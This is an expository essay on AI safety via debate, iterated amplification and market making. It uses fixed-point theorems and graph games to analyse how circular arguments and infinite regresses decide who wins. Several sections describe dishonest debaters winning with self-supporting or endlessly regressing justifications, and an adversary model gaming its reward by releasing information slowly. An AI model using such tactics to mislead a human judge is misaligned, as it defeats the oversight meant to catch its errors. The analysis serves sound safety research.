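# Circular arguments in AI debate: when a debate has a determined winner

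## Debate, argument graphs and what a determined outcome means

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for a person to check alone. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a human judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that two capable opponents would break a hard dispute into smaller and smaller ones until they reached a claim the judge could check directly.

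That hope depends on every chain of reasons coming to an end, and some don't. A debater can justify one claim by a second and the second by the first, or can keep backing each reason with another forever. It is not obvious what happens in such a debate, or whether either side can still force a win. People who work on debate have discussed the problem mostly in forum threads that began in 2020. Most of the relevant theorems come from other fields, chiefly game theory and argumentation theory (the formal study of arguments that support and attack one another), so much of what follows is inferred to apply to AI debate but hasn't been proved for it.

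### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "reward whoever told you the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some judges and subjects and fail for others. Where it holds, a debater who expects a strong opponent should prefer to tell the truth, because the opponent could expose a lie.

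Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters leave many considerations undiscussed, such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway, she loses, since she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. A transcript therefore follows one path down an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about an opening move from a single game between two Go professionals.

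How much can one path settle? To get a precise answer they replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Suppose Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y. Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

in words, when she has a statement that survives every reply. Each further round adds a quantifier. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is a theorem about unlimited debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call its extension to human judges an analogy.

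Counting primes shows the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, after about n rounds, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can settle a dispute about exponentially many numbers with some addition and one primality test. This works because every challenge makes the interval smaller.

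*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar descent for circuits of AND and OR gates whose inputs the judge can look up. One prover claims that the circuit outputs 0. At an AND gate, this prover has to point to an input that is 0, and at an OR gate, the other prover has to point to an input that is 1. They follow one wire at a time down to an input bit, which the judge reads. The number of bits the judge must read is at most the depth of the circuit plus one. The circuit has no loops, so the descent always reaches an input bit.

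Much of the recent theory of debate deals with a different problem, obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a debater can break a claim into sub-claims, one of them false, without either debater knowing which. The argument tree in such a case does end in claims that can be checked directly, but the debaters don't know which branch leads to the error. A circular argument never reaches claims of that kind, even if both debaters understand exactly how it works.

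### Amplification, HCH and factored cognition

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, another proposal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a question into sub-questions, hands each to a copy of the current AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to imitate the combined result, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The idealised form of this is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Pace credits to Paul Christiano in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In HCH, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine, so Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. If every copy passes the question on unchanged, no copy does any work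 towards answering it.

Both schemes rely on factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the comments under Abram Demski's forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, one participant separates two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that a person can answer any question directly or find a decomposition that leads to the right answer. The weak version holds only that for each correct answer there is a tree of sub-questions in which the person can verify every leaf and every step. Amplification needs the strong version, but the weak one is enough for debate if the debaters can find the tree, since they do the searching. Demski still worries that a dishonest debater might present a tree that has no flaw at any single step but never ends.

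### Argument graphs

An argument graph makes that worry easier to handle by showing claims as points and the relations between them as arrows. A support arrow leads from a claim to a claim it rests on, and an attack arrow leads from an argument to one it counts against. A cycle is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point. In a support cycle each claim rests on itself, directly or through the others, and in an attack cycle each argument has an attacker in the cycle. An infinite regress is a chain of justification that never repeats and never reaches a checkable claim.

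One small graph is enough for most purposes:

- g is checkable, and true.
- A rests on g.
- P rests on Q, and Q rests on P.
- R rests on A alone or on P alone. Either will do.
- S needs both A and P.

Suppose a historian makes five claims about a merchant. A is the claim that the merchant paid a debt in person in Lisbon, as recorded on a ledger page (g) that the judge can read. P is the claim that the merchant's diary is genuine, for which the historian cites a letter whose writer vouches for the diary. Q is the claim that this letter is genuine, for which the historian cites the diary, where the merchant mentions receiving the letter. R is the claim that the merchant visited Lisbon, which either A or P would establish. S is the claim that the debt he paid is the one described in the diary, and the historian needs both A and P to support it.

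A claim is grounded if its support leads in finitely many steps to checkable claims that are true. Here g, A and R are grounded, but P and Q are not, and neither is S, because it depends on P. An ungrounded claim may still be true. The diary could be genuine even though the historian lacks independent evidence for it.

Debaters move through this graph one statement at a time, so to them it looks like a tree. Unfolding the graph into that tree puts a claim at the top, its reasons below it, their reasons below those, and so on, with a new copy of a claim each time it comes up. Starting from P, two points and two arrows unfold into an endless branch of P, Q, P, Q and so on. Under R, one branch stops at g after two steps and the other never stops. An infinite regress also unfolds into an endless branch, but nothing on it recurs, so an opponent has no repetition to point at.

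The walk that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for circuits can also be tried on the graph, with a proponent who defends a claim and an opponent who questions it. At R one reason suffices, so the proponent chooses which to give and picks A. The opponent questions A, the proponent points to g, and the judge checks the ledger. At S the proponent needs both reasons, so the opponent chooses which to question and picks P. The proponent supports P with Q, and when the opponent questions Q, the proponent offers P again. The theorem about circuits no longer applies, because its proof needs a walk that reaches an input. In the original debate game, the limit on statements would end the exchange at some point and leave the judge to rule on a claim that the judge can't check.

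### What "determined" can mean

There are four ways to ask whether such a debate has a determined outcome, and the answer can be yes to three of them and no to the fourth.

Game theorists call a win-or-lose game determined when one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. Every debate of fixed length with two possible verdicts and a deterministic judge is determined, and the definitions in Brown-Cohen and colleagues make it clear why. Either the prover who speaks first has an opening such that, for every reply, there is a next statement, and so on, leading to a verdict of 0, or for every opening there is a reply, and so on, leading to a verdict of 1. Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true. This argument applies whether or not the judge is sensible. It does not apply as it stands to exchanges with no last statement, because winning strategies in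 endless games need more careful treatment.

The rules might also allow draws, either by letting the judge answer "I don't know" or by giving an endless exchange to neither side. Under the second rule, P is a draw, because the proponent can always give another reason and the opponent can always ask another question. S is also a draw, because the opponent can steer the debate towards P but can't do any better than that. The proponent still wins R by never mentioning the diary.

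Nash equilibria of the same debate can lead to different verdicts, even though they have the same expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, rely on the standard theorem that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoff. In their model, called feature debate, a world is an infinite list of features. The two debaters commit to answers and then take turns revealing true features, N each, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Suppose the question is whether an odd or an even number of certain features equal 1, and the judge expects nearly all features to be 0 when in fact they are all 1. Every revelation then swings the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in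 the other, and whoever speaks last wins. In this extreme case every answer between 0 and 1 is optimal, so the verdict can be anything, but the expected payoff is always zero because a coin flip decides who speaks first.

In games that are not zero-sum, even the payoffs can differ between equilibria. Demski's post proposes such a game, and he grants that honesty may be only one of its equilibria. By contrast, Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proves that under a new protocol, being honest and correct is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, provided the problem has a sufficiently stable decomposition into sub-problems. A claim whose only decomposition leads back to itself is unlikely to meet that condition, though this is an inference from the setting, not a theorem.

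For safety, the most important question is whether the verdict is correct. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth promoting if optimal play always ends in an answer with no error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) splits correctness into two guarantees, completeness and soundness, and proves each for its protocol. Completeness means that an honest first debater can always defeat a dishonest second one. Soundness means that whatever dishonest strategy the first debater uses, the second can gain an advantage with only slightly more computation. Proving that one of the debaters can force a win does not establish completeness or soundness.

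Kovařík and Carey's "unfair questions" show that a debate can have a determined winner and still reach a false answer, even without circular arguments. In one example, each feature of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the first five are all 1, which they are. One debater answers 1 (yes), the other answers 0 (no), and each may reveal three features. The honest debater reveals three of the five, and the liar reveals three irrelevant features. Two relevant features remain hidden, so the judge puts the probability of "yes" at 1/4. This is closer to 0 than to 1, so the liar wins outright, and the honest debater could not have done better. If the debaters may choose their answers freely, the only optimal answer is 1/4, so all equilibria agree on a false answer.

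The experiment in Irving and colleagues' paper suggests that this can also happen outside the model. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate, so the liar still won on about one image in nine. The debaters used tree search and did not play perfectly, so these losses don't prove that the liar could force a win on each of those images. Some of the losses occurred because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater defending a 5, for example, could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

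A support cycle produces the same kind of failure more easily. Suppose the diary is a forgery, the proponent defends P, and the judge finds for the proponent unless the opponent leads the debate to a claim that the judge can see is false. The proponent answers every challenge to P with Q and every challenge to Q with P until the statements run out. The opponent never reaches a claim that the judge could check, so the proponent always wins. If an unresolved claim instead counts against the person who made it, the opponent always wins, even if the diary is genuine.

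## Circular support and the sets of claims it allows

In the debate about the historian's diary, the winner depended on what the judge does with a claim that nobody can resolve. The arrows in the graph don't determine this, because they are consistent with accepting both the diary and the letter that vouches for it, or neither. We can use an old theorem about sets to work out exactly how much freedom a graph of this kind leaves in which claims to accept. Applying the theorem to AI debate means assuming that the judge accepts a claim whenever they already accept enough reasons for it, which real judges will do only roughly.

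### The support operator

Take any set X of claims that somebody accepts, and write F(X) for the set of claims that X supports. A claim belongs to F(X) if it is checkable and true, or if X contains enough reasons for it. On the historian's graph the rules are:

- g is in F(X) whatever X is, because the judge can read the ledger.
- A is in F(X) when X contains g.
- P is in F(X) when X contains Q, and Q is in F(X) when X contains P.
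- R is in F(X) when X contains A or P.
- S is in F(X) when X contains both A and P.

F is the support operator. A set of claims X is a fixed point of F when F(X) = X. A person who accepts exactly the claims in a fixed point has enough reason for each of them and accepts every claim that those claims support.

The operator is monotone, which means that adding claims to X never removes any from F(X). If X ⊆ Y, then F(X) ⊆ F(Y). Attack arrows would break this property, because accepting one more argument could then force a person to give up another.

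By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, every monotone operator on sets has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others, and a greatest fixed point, which contains all the others. The two may be the same. The theorem also holds for complete lattices, which are orderings where every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, but sets of claims are enough here.

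To prove this, call a set X closed if F(X) ⊆ X, so that X already contains everything it supports. The set of all claims is closed, so closed sets exist. Let L be the intersection of all closed sets. For every closed X we have L ⊆ X, and therefore F(L) ⊆ F(X) ⊆ X. Since F(L) lies inside every closed set, F(L) ⊆ L. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is also closed and L ⊆ F(L). Hence F(L) = L. Every fixed point is closed and therefore contains L, so L is the least fixed point. The same argument with the inclusions reversed shows that the greatest fixed point is the union of all sets X with X ⊆ F(X), that is, of all sets that support each of their own members.

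On a finite graph nobody needs to form these intersections and unions. To find the least fixed point, start with nothing and apply F until the set stops growing:

F(∅) = {g}
F({g}) = {g, A}
F({g, A}) = {g, A, R}
F({g, A, R}) = {g, A, R}

The least fixed point is therefore {g, A, R}, which is the set of grounded claims. Starting with all six claims and applying F until the set stops shrinking gives the greatest fixed point. Here the set never shrinks, because P and Q support each other and both of S's reasons are present, so the greatest fixed point is {g, A, P, Q, R, S}.

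There are no other fixed points. Every fixed point contains g, hence A, hence R. It contains P exactly when it contains Q. Since A is always present, it contains S exactly when it contains P. So a fixed point contains either all of P, Q and S or none of them.

Each additional independent loop doubles the number of fixed points. If the historian had ten pairs of documents, with each document supporting only the other in its pair, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed points, one for each set of pairs a reader might trust.

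Neither the least nor the greatest fixed point is sure to match the facts. The least leaves out P even if the diary is genuine, and the greatest includes P even if the diary is a forgery. The two default rules that decided the debate over the forged diary correspond to these two sets. Counting an unresolved claim against the debater who made it favours the least fixed point, and letting the claim stand favours the greatest. To make this correspondence exact, we need rules for endless play. Accepting the greatest fixed point is sound in some subjects, though nothing about the merchant's papers suggests that they are one of them.

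### Why checking each step is not enough

Suppose the judge audits a list of accepted claims one at a time, checking that each claim in the graph is on the list exactly when enough of its reasons are. The list g, A, R passes all six tests, and so does the list of all six claims. Both lists are fixed points, and every fixed point passes because F(X) = X means that X passes every test. More care or more time would not change the result, since neither list contains a faulty step. To tell the lists apart, the judge has to follow the whole route of support down from P and see whether it ever reaches something checkable.

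The weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis has the same gap. It requires only a tree in which a person can verify every leaf and every step. The endless tree under P meets this requirement because every step is valid and there are no leaves to verify. In the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the person who formulated the hypothesis later acknowledged that the tree could be infinite unless something guarantees that it stops, and that the hypothesis should probably require a finite tree.

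### The same fault in amplification

Iterated amplification also has this problem, though nobody in it is trying to win an argument. A commenter on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) gives an example in HCH, the idealised tree of humans who consult one another. One human, H1, receives the question "what is 100 + 100?" and a budget of 3, which limits how far down the questions may go. H1 asks H2 "what is 2 × 100?" with a budget of 2. H2 asks H3 "what is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 1. H3 has nobody left to ask and says 150. H2 reports 150, and so does H1.

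The sum of 100 and 100 stands in for a question that is too hard for one person, who can easily check the rewording but not the answer. Every step in the chain is correct, because twice 100 is 100 plus 100, and the only mistake is the guess at the bottom.

Write a for the answer to "what is 100 + 100?" and b for the answer to "what is 2 × 100?". The humans' procedure amounts to two equations:

a = b
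b = a

These equations hold for 200, 150, minus 7 and every other number, as long as both questions get the same answer. The procedure has infinitely many fixed points, and the equations give no grounds for preferring the true one.

A bigger budget doesn't help. With a budget of a thousand, the question passes through a thousand people and the last one still has to guess. The commenter notes that the answer stays the same as the budget goes to infinity, if everybody keeps rewording the question in this way. The answer could even fail to converge. If the last person would answer "what is 2 × 100?" correctly and get only the sum wrong, odd budgets give 150 and even budgets give 200.

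The example assumes that humans lower in the tree don't see the questions higher up. If H3 had known what H1 was asked, H3 could have noticed that the question was repeated. H3 could also have said "I don't know", and if H2 and H1 had passed that on, the tree would have returned no answer instead of a false one. Returning no answer corresponds to the least fixed point, with "no answer" ranking below every number. Computer scientists use the same convention to define the meaning of programs that call themselves forever.

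In training, a model takes the place of the lower humans and learns to imitate the person who consults it. Suppose the model currently answers 150 to both questions. To answer either question, the person asks the model the other one and reports 150. The model's answer already matches the person's, so training has nothing to correct. A model that answers 200 to both is just as stable. Hubinger, in a reply in the same thread, says that HCH can have several fixed points when people don't break questions into smaller ones, and that whatever selects among them could strongly influence the result. In practice, the selection might depend on how the model answered before training or on the order of the questions in training.

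Requiring every sub-question to be smaller than the question it came from prevents circular support. Suppose each question has a size, a whole number from 0 upwards, and people answer questions of size 0 directly and pass on only sub-questions of strictly smaller size. Then exactly one set of answers satisfies all the equations. The proof is by induction on size. The direct answers settle every question of size 0, and once all questions smaller than n are settled, their answers determine the answers to questions of size n. A budget of n + 1 is always enough to answer a question of size n.

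For 100 + 100, the size could be the number of digits after the first. H1 asks "what is 10 + 10?" and plans to multiply the answer by ten. H2 asks "what is 1 + 1?", with the same plan. H3 says 2, so H2 answers 20 and H1 answers 200. A unique answer can still be false, because if H3 said 3, H1 would just as reliably answer 300. But the error would then be in H3's answer, where someone could look for it.

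It is unclear how often people can find a measure like that. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes recursive debates as breaking a complex problem into simpler subproblems. For arithmetic or circuits, "simpler" has an obvious meaning. Hubinger thinks that a human could, at least in theory, ensure an argument without loops for any computable claim. The commenter who raised the problem replies that people won't manage it in practice, and compares Hubinger's claim to the claim that a person could in theory supply a perfect reward for everything they want. The commenter is willing to assume loop-free decompositions for the simple algorithmic tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, but doubts that anyone could say in general what the simpler case is. In the diary example, it isn't clear in what sense "is this letter genuine?" is a smaller question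 than "is this diary genuine?", and the historian reasons from each document to the other.

### Market making

Hubinger's post mainly describes a different way to train an AI system to answer questions, derived from debate. The method uses two models, M and Adv, and a human. M predicts what the human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. Adv then produces an argument meant to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. M receives the argument and predicts again, Adv responds to the new prediction, and the exchange continues until M's predictions stop changing. The developers then discard Adv and use M, which should report what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument.

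The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market, where a "yes" share pays one dollar if an event happens and a "no" share pays one dollar if it doesn't. Suppose "yes" costs 40 cents, "no" costs 60 cents, and a trader with one dollar can influence the event. If the trader can raise its probability to 70%, the dollar buys 2.5 "yes" shares worth 70 cents each, for an expected gain of 75 cents. If the trader can lower the probability to 10%, the dollar buys one and two-thirds "no" shares worth 90 cents each, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Either way, the trader earns more by moving the probability further from the price. A stable price therefore suggests that no available action would move the probability away from it. In Hubinger's scheme, M sets the price, Adv is the trader and the actions are arguments, so a stable prediction estimates what he calls a sort of reflective equilibrium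 of the human's beliefs.

Both models have to be myopic, so that each optimizes only its score in the current step. An Adv that planned ahead could score higher by releasing its information in tiny pieces. Hubinger reports that Katja Grace had proposed paying a liar for information that changes your mind, and that Christiano gave up on her idea because of this problem. Hubinger sees the myopia requirement as an advantage because he expects myopia within a single step to be easier to verify than myopia over a whole debate.

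One commenter objects that a human who no longer changes their mind may still be wrong. Hubinger partly agrees and lists as one risk that false arguments might convince the human more than true ones. Circular arguments raise a more specific version of this worry. They are possible because of a feature Hubinger added to make the method more powerful.

The commenter had argued that market making is weaker than debate. Suppose the human wants the sum of N numbers and can add only two at a time. In a debate, the transcript needs only about log N statements, because the debaters can halve the list at each step, as in the debate about counting primes. In market making, the human has to reach the answer from the transcript alone and has no reason to believe Adv's claim about half of the list. The transcript therefore needs about N statements. Hubinger replies that Adv can cite M's predictions. The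 human listens to only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, Adv may state that number. For a longer list, Adv may say that M predicts x for the first half and y for the second half, and that x + y = z.

Hubinger proves by induction that if Adv can't exploit M anywhere, M's totals must all be right. M has to be right about lists with one number, since otherwise Adv could read the number out. If M is right about all lists shorter than n, then x and y are correct for a list of length n and the human can check the addition, so Adv could exploit any wrong total. Hubinger suggests that the method extends to every problem an algorithm can decide. Another commenter replies that debate would cover as many problems under an equally strong assumption, and that with a partly trained M, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain grows with n.

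The proof works because each half is shorter than the whole. Without that condition, Adv can justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify "2 + 5 = 8" by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. This example comes from the first commenter, who asks the reader to imagine much longer equations, where the human can check the rearrangement but not the totals. Each false answer then supports the other. Adv gains nothing by repeating them, because the human gives the answer M predicted, so the exchange can stop there.

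Whether it stops there depends on what else Adv could say. The commenter thinks the problem may be unimportant, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and M is very unlikely to be wrong in the same way on all of them. The false pair survives only if M's other predictions agree with it. If M also predicts that 3 + 5 = 8, for example, Adv can use that to argue for 8 − 5 = 3 and collect its reward. To prevent this, M would need to do something like add one too many whenever it adds 5 and subtract one too many whenever it subtracts 5, and even then an argument that adds 4 and then 1 might expose the error. This is a reasonable hope for arithmetic, where so many claims are connected, but a weaker one for the diary and the letter, which are connected only to each other.

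Another comment in the thread suggests that the human should be more convinced by calculations that build up from simpler cases, especially if the human knows that a partly trained M is more often right about those cases. Correct answers would then "creep up" from short lists to long ones during training. According to the comment, though, this is less natural where there is no obvious notion of a simpler case.

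Market making might also have no equilibrium. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees a fixed point only for monotone operators, and human opinion isn't monotone, since a new argument can undo what an earlier one established. The first commenter observes that if, for every possible answer, Adv can say something that shifts the human to another answer, then no answer is stable, including the true one. In the commenter's example, the human estimates the number of heads among N coins, looking at one coin at a time and counting every unseen coin as half a head. An Adv that reveals one random coin per turn shifts the human's estimate by half a head each time and keeps getting reward. If M announced the right count at the start, Adv would get no reward, so the commenter guesses that training would not lead to that outcome. Hubinger replies that an Adv that accounts for how its own behavior has shaped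 M isn't myopic in the sense he requires. Neither proves the point, and the commenter talks about writing code to test it.

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) shows that language models with public weights can play the parts of the scheme. However, it leaves out the training steps, and which equilibrium the models reach depends on training.

### The broken link between HCH and debate

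Some of people's confidence in debate comes from their confidence in HCH. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes introduces debate through amplification, which has an implicit tree of questions and answers like the one in HCH, and presents debate as an efficient way to find what such a tree would produce. Demski sets out the reasoning in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. If HCH is a gold standard for good answers, a proof that debate approximates HCH would give some assurance about debate. He is unsure whether HCH is such a standard and whether debate approximates it.

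A commenter in the market-making thread describes how such a proof might go. If an HCH tree computes an answer, a debater can use the tree as an argument, supporting each claim with the answers returned by the humans one level down. Whatever trust we have in HCH then carries over to debate. But debaters don't have to take their arguments from an HCH tree, and a clever one might defend a claim with reasons that lead back to it. If such an argument can win, winning no longer shows that any tree of humans would have reached the same answer. The commenter concludes that circular arguments seem to break the link between HCH and debate.

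The argument shows that the proof has a gap, but not that debate and HCH give different answers. They might still agree if the rules made circular arguments lose, for instance by penalizing a debater for going deeper. The commenter also suggests that amplification may be in a better position because it imitates HCH more directly. The 100 + 100 example was the reply to that suggestion. Amplification may well keep its link to HCH, but HCH itself can return whatever number the last human guessed, so the link is useful only where the questions get smaller.

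Debate can therefore inherit the reliability of HCH only if every branch of the tree of humans ends and the debaters' arguments follow trees whose branches all end. Proving one of these conditions wouldn't prove the other.

### Loops and infinite regresses

Forum discussions often state the requirement using a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a graph with arrows but no loops. This is enough for a finite set of claims, because a path that never returns to an earlier claim must end. Demski uses an argument that 2 + 2 = 5 to show that it isn't enough when there are infinitely many claims.

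In the comments under Demski's post, another participant claimed that honesty always wins if the honest debater goes first and has a finite tree to draw on. The participant reasoned that the honest debater states the answer with its immediate reasons, the opponent has to challenge one of them, and each challenge brings the debate a step closer to a claim that the judge can verify. Demski objected that the opponent might offer a rival argument instead of challenging anything.

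In his example the first debater says that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6, and since 3 is one more than 2, the sum 2 + 2 has to be one less than 6. Asked which of the honest debater's assumptions is wrong, the opponent claims not to know. Perhaps the mistake lies deep in a huge tree. Something must be wrong, the opponent says, because 2 + 2 is 5. If the judge then asks about 2 + 3, the opponent carries on in the same way:

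2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6
2 + 3 = 6, because 2 + 4 = 7
2 + 4 = 7, because 2 + 5 = 8

and so on forever. Write Cₙ for the claim that 2 + n = n + 3. Every Cₙ is false, and every one of them follows correctly from Cₙ₊₁ by subtracting 1 from both sides. The opponent could have defended any other answer just as well, for example 2 + 2 = 100, because 2 + 3 = 101.

Under the support operator, this chain behaves like the loop of diary and letter. If a fixed point contains some Cₙ, it must also contain Cₙ₊₁, because nothing else supports Cₙ, and the claim before Cₙ, because Cₙ supports it. So a fixed point contains either the whole chain or none of it. The least fixed point is empty, and the greatest contains every false sum on the list.

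The honest debater could use the same relation in the other direction, arguing that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 + 1 = 3, and that 2 + 1 = 3 because 2 + 0 = 2, which the judge can see is true. An opponent who defended 5 this way would arrive at 2 + 0 = 3 and lose. The honest argument and the earlier argument for 5 both use the fact that adding one more to a number makes the sum one larger. The honest argument ends because its numbers get smaller, while the size requirement that repaired the 100 + 100 example would rule out the earlier one.

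In a debate, an opponent can expose a loop once a claim comes up again, and a chain drawn from m claims has to repeat one by its (m + 1)th statement. Demski's chain never repeats a claim. A limit on the length of statements would force the chain to end, since there are only finitely many short statements. But if the debaters may use numbers of up to 90 digits, it can go on for about 10⁹⁰ steps, far longer than any debate.

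The honest debater can still ask how big the opponent's tree is. In an endless debate, any finite answer would eventually prove false. But Demski points out that in a finite debate of unknown length, the opponent can name a size so large that nobody will reach the contradiction, or keep talking about something else. He accepts the other participant's argument if the rules force the debate to continue inside the honest debater's tree. He would also accept it for an endless debate if the judge assumes that a debater who repeatedly dodges a question is lying.

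## Whether one debater can always force a win

Demski accepts an endless debate on the condition that the judge treats repeated dodging as lying. This condition is a rule for deciding who wins a debate that never stops. Mathematicians have studied games with such rules since the 1950s and can prove who wins under each of them. Their theorems cover abstract games in which players take turns and see every move. Applying them to AI debate means assuming that both debaters know the whole argument graph and that the judge follows the rules without error.

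### The graph as a game

Blumensath's *Combinatorial Games* describes a game for rules of the form "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion". The historian's graph consists of such rules. The proponent picks an argument for the current claim. The opponent then picks one of that argument's premises to question, and that premise becomes the next claim. A player who can't move on their turn loses.

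A true checkable claim comes with an argument that has no premises, because the judge can simply look. The opponent then has nothing to question and loses. A false checkable claim has no argument at all, so the proponent loses there. Written with an arrow from premises to conclusion, the historian's seven arguments are:

- ⇒ g
- g ⇒ A
- Q ⇒ P
- P ⇒ Q
- A ⇒ R
- P ⇒ R
- A, P ⇒ S

With the six claims, that makes thirteen positions. The proponent moves at claims and the opponent moves at arguments.

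### Debates with a last move

If no debate can last longer than N moves, the earlier argument about quantifiers shows that one of the debaters can force a win. We can find out which one by labelling every finished transcript with the winner's name and working backwards. Once all the continuations of an unfinished transcript are labelled, we label that transcript with the name of the debater whose turn it is if any continuation has their name, and with the other debater's name if none does. After at most N rounds of labelling, the empty transcript has a name on it, and that debater wins by always moving to a transcript labelled with their own name.

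This method is backward induction. The theorem is usually named after Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. With a third label for draws, it guarantees that the opening position in chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but nobody knows which. Similarly, a proof that one debater can force a win doesn't mean that a trained system will find the winning strategy. A debate with twenty turns and ten possible statements at each turn has 10²⁰ complete transcripts.

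Without the limit N, a debate that starts from P has no finished transcripts to begin from. Computing the winner directly doesn't help either, because finding out who wins at P requires knowing who wins at Q, which requires knowing who wins at P. Blumensath notes that a recursive procedure of this kind may never stop on a graph with a cycle. The humans who kept rewording "100 + 100" had the same problem.

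### Labelling a graph that has loops

The remedy is to start from the positions where a player is stuck and to label another position only when its label follows from those already there. Game theorists call the resulting set of positions the player's attractor. A position where the proponent moves joins the proponent's attractor if at least one move leads into it. A position where the opponent moves joins if every move leads into it. On the historian's graph this goes as follows:

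1. The argument ⇒ g joins, because the opponent has nothing to question.
2. The claim g joins, because the proponent can move to ⇒ g.
3. The argument g ⇒ A joins, because g is its only premise.
4. The claim A joins.
5. The argument A ⇒ R joins. The argument A, P ⇒ S doesn't, because the opponent can still question P.
6. The claim R joins.

After that, no more positions can join. The step at which a position joins also measures how far the proponent is from winning, so it is a ranking function.

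The opponent's attractor starts from false checkable claims. The graph has none, so this attractor is empty. That leaves seven positions without a label: the claims P, Q and S, and the arguments Q ⇒ P; P ⇒ Q; P ⇒ R; and A, P ⇒ S.

From these seven positions, the opponent can always keep the proponent from reaching the attractor. The proponent can't move into the attractor from an unlabelled claim, because a claim with such a move would already have joined it. An unlabelled argument must have at least one premise outside the attractor, or it would have joined too, so the opponent can always choose a premise that stays outside. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states this as a general property of attractors.

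Blumensath gives a version of the labelling that runs in time proportional to the number of positions and moves. Each argument has a counter that starts at its number of premises and drops by one whenever the proponent wins a premise. When the counter reaches zero, the proponent wins the argument. The counter of A, P ⇒ S starts at 2, drops to 1 when A joins the positions the proponent wins, and stays there. The algorithm determines who would win with perfect play, but a judge couldn't use it, because debate is meant for questions whose graphs are far too large to write out.

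### Three rules for endless play

The labels show who wins from every position where a player can force the debate to end in their favor. The outcome from the remaining positions depends on how the rules score an endless debate.

If endless play counts against the proponent, the proponent wins exactly the positions in the proponent's attractor. The claims among these positions are g, A and R, which form the least fixed point of the support operator F. The two sets match because a claim joins the attractor when some argument for it has only premises that have already joined, which is also the condition for F to add a claim. Blumensath proves in general that the proponent wins exactly the claims in the smallest set that satisfies all the rules.

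If endless play counts against the opponent, the opponent wins only from its attractor, which is empty, so the proponent wins all six claims, and these form the greatest fixed point. A claim is outside the opponent's attractor exactly when some argument for it has only premises that are also outside. The claims outside the attractor are therefore a fixed point, and it is the largest one because the attractor contains only what it must.

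Blumensath counts endless play as a draw. Under this convention, the proponent wins g, A and R, while P, Q and S are drawn. On any graph, the proponent wins the claims in the least fixed point, the opponent wins those outside the greatest fixed point, and the remaining claims are draws. Blumensath proves that, from a drawn position, each player has a strategy that never loses.

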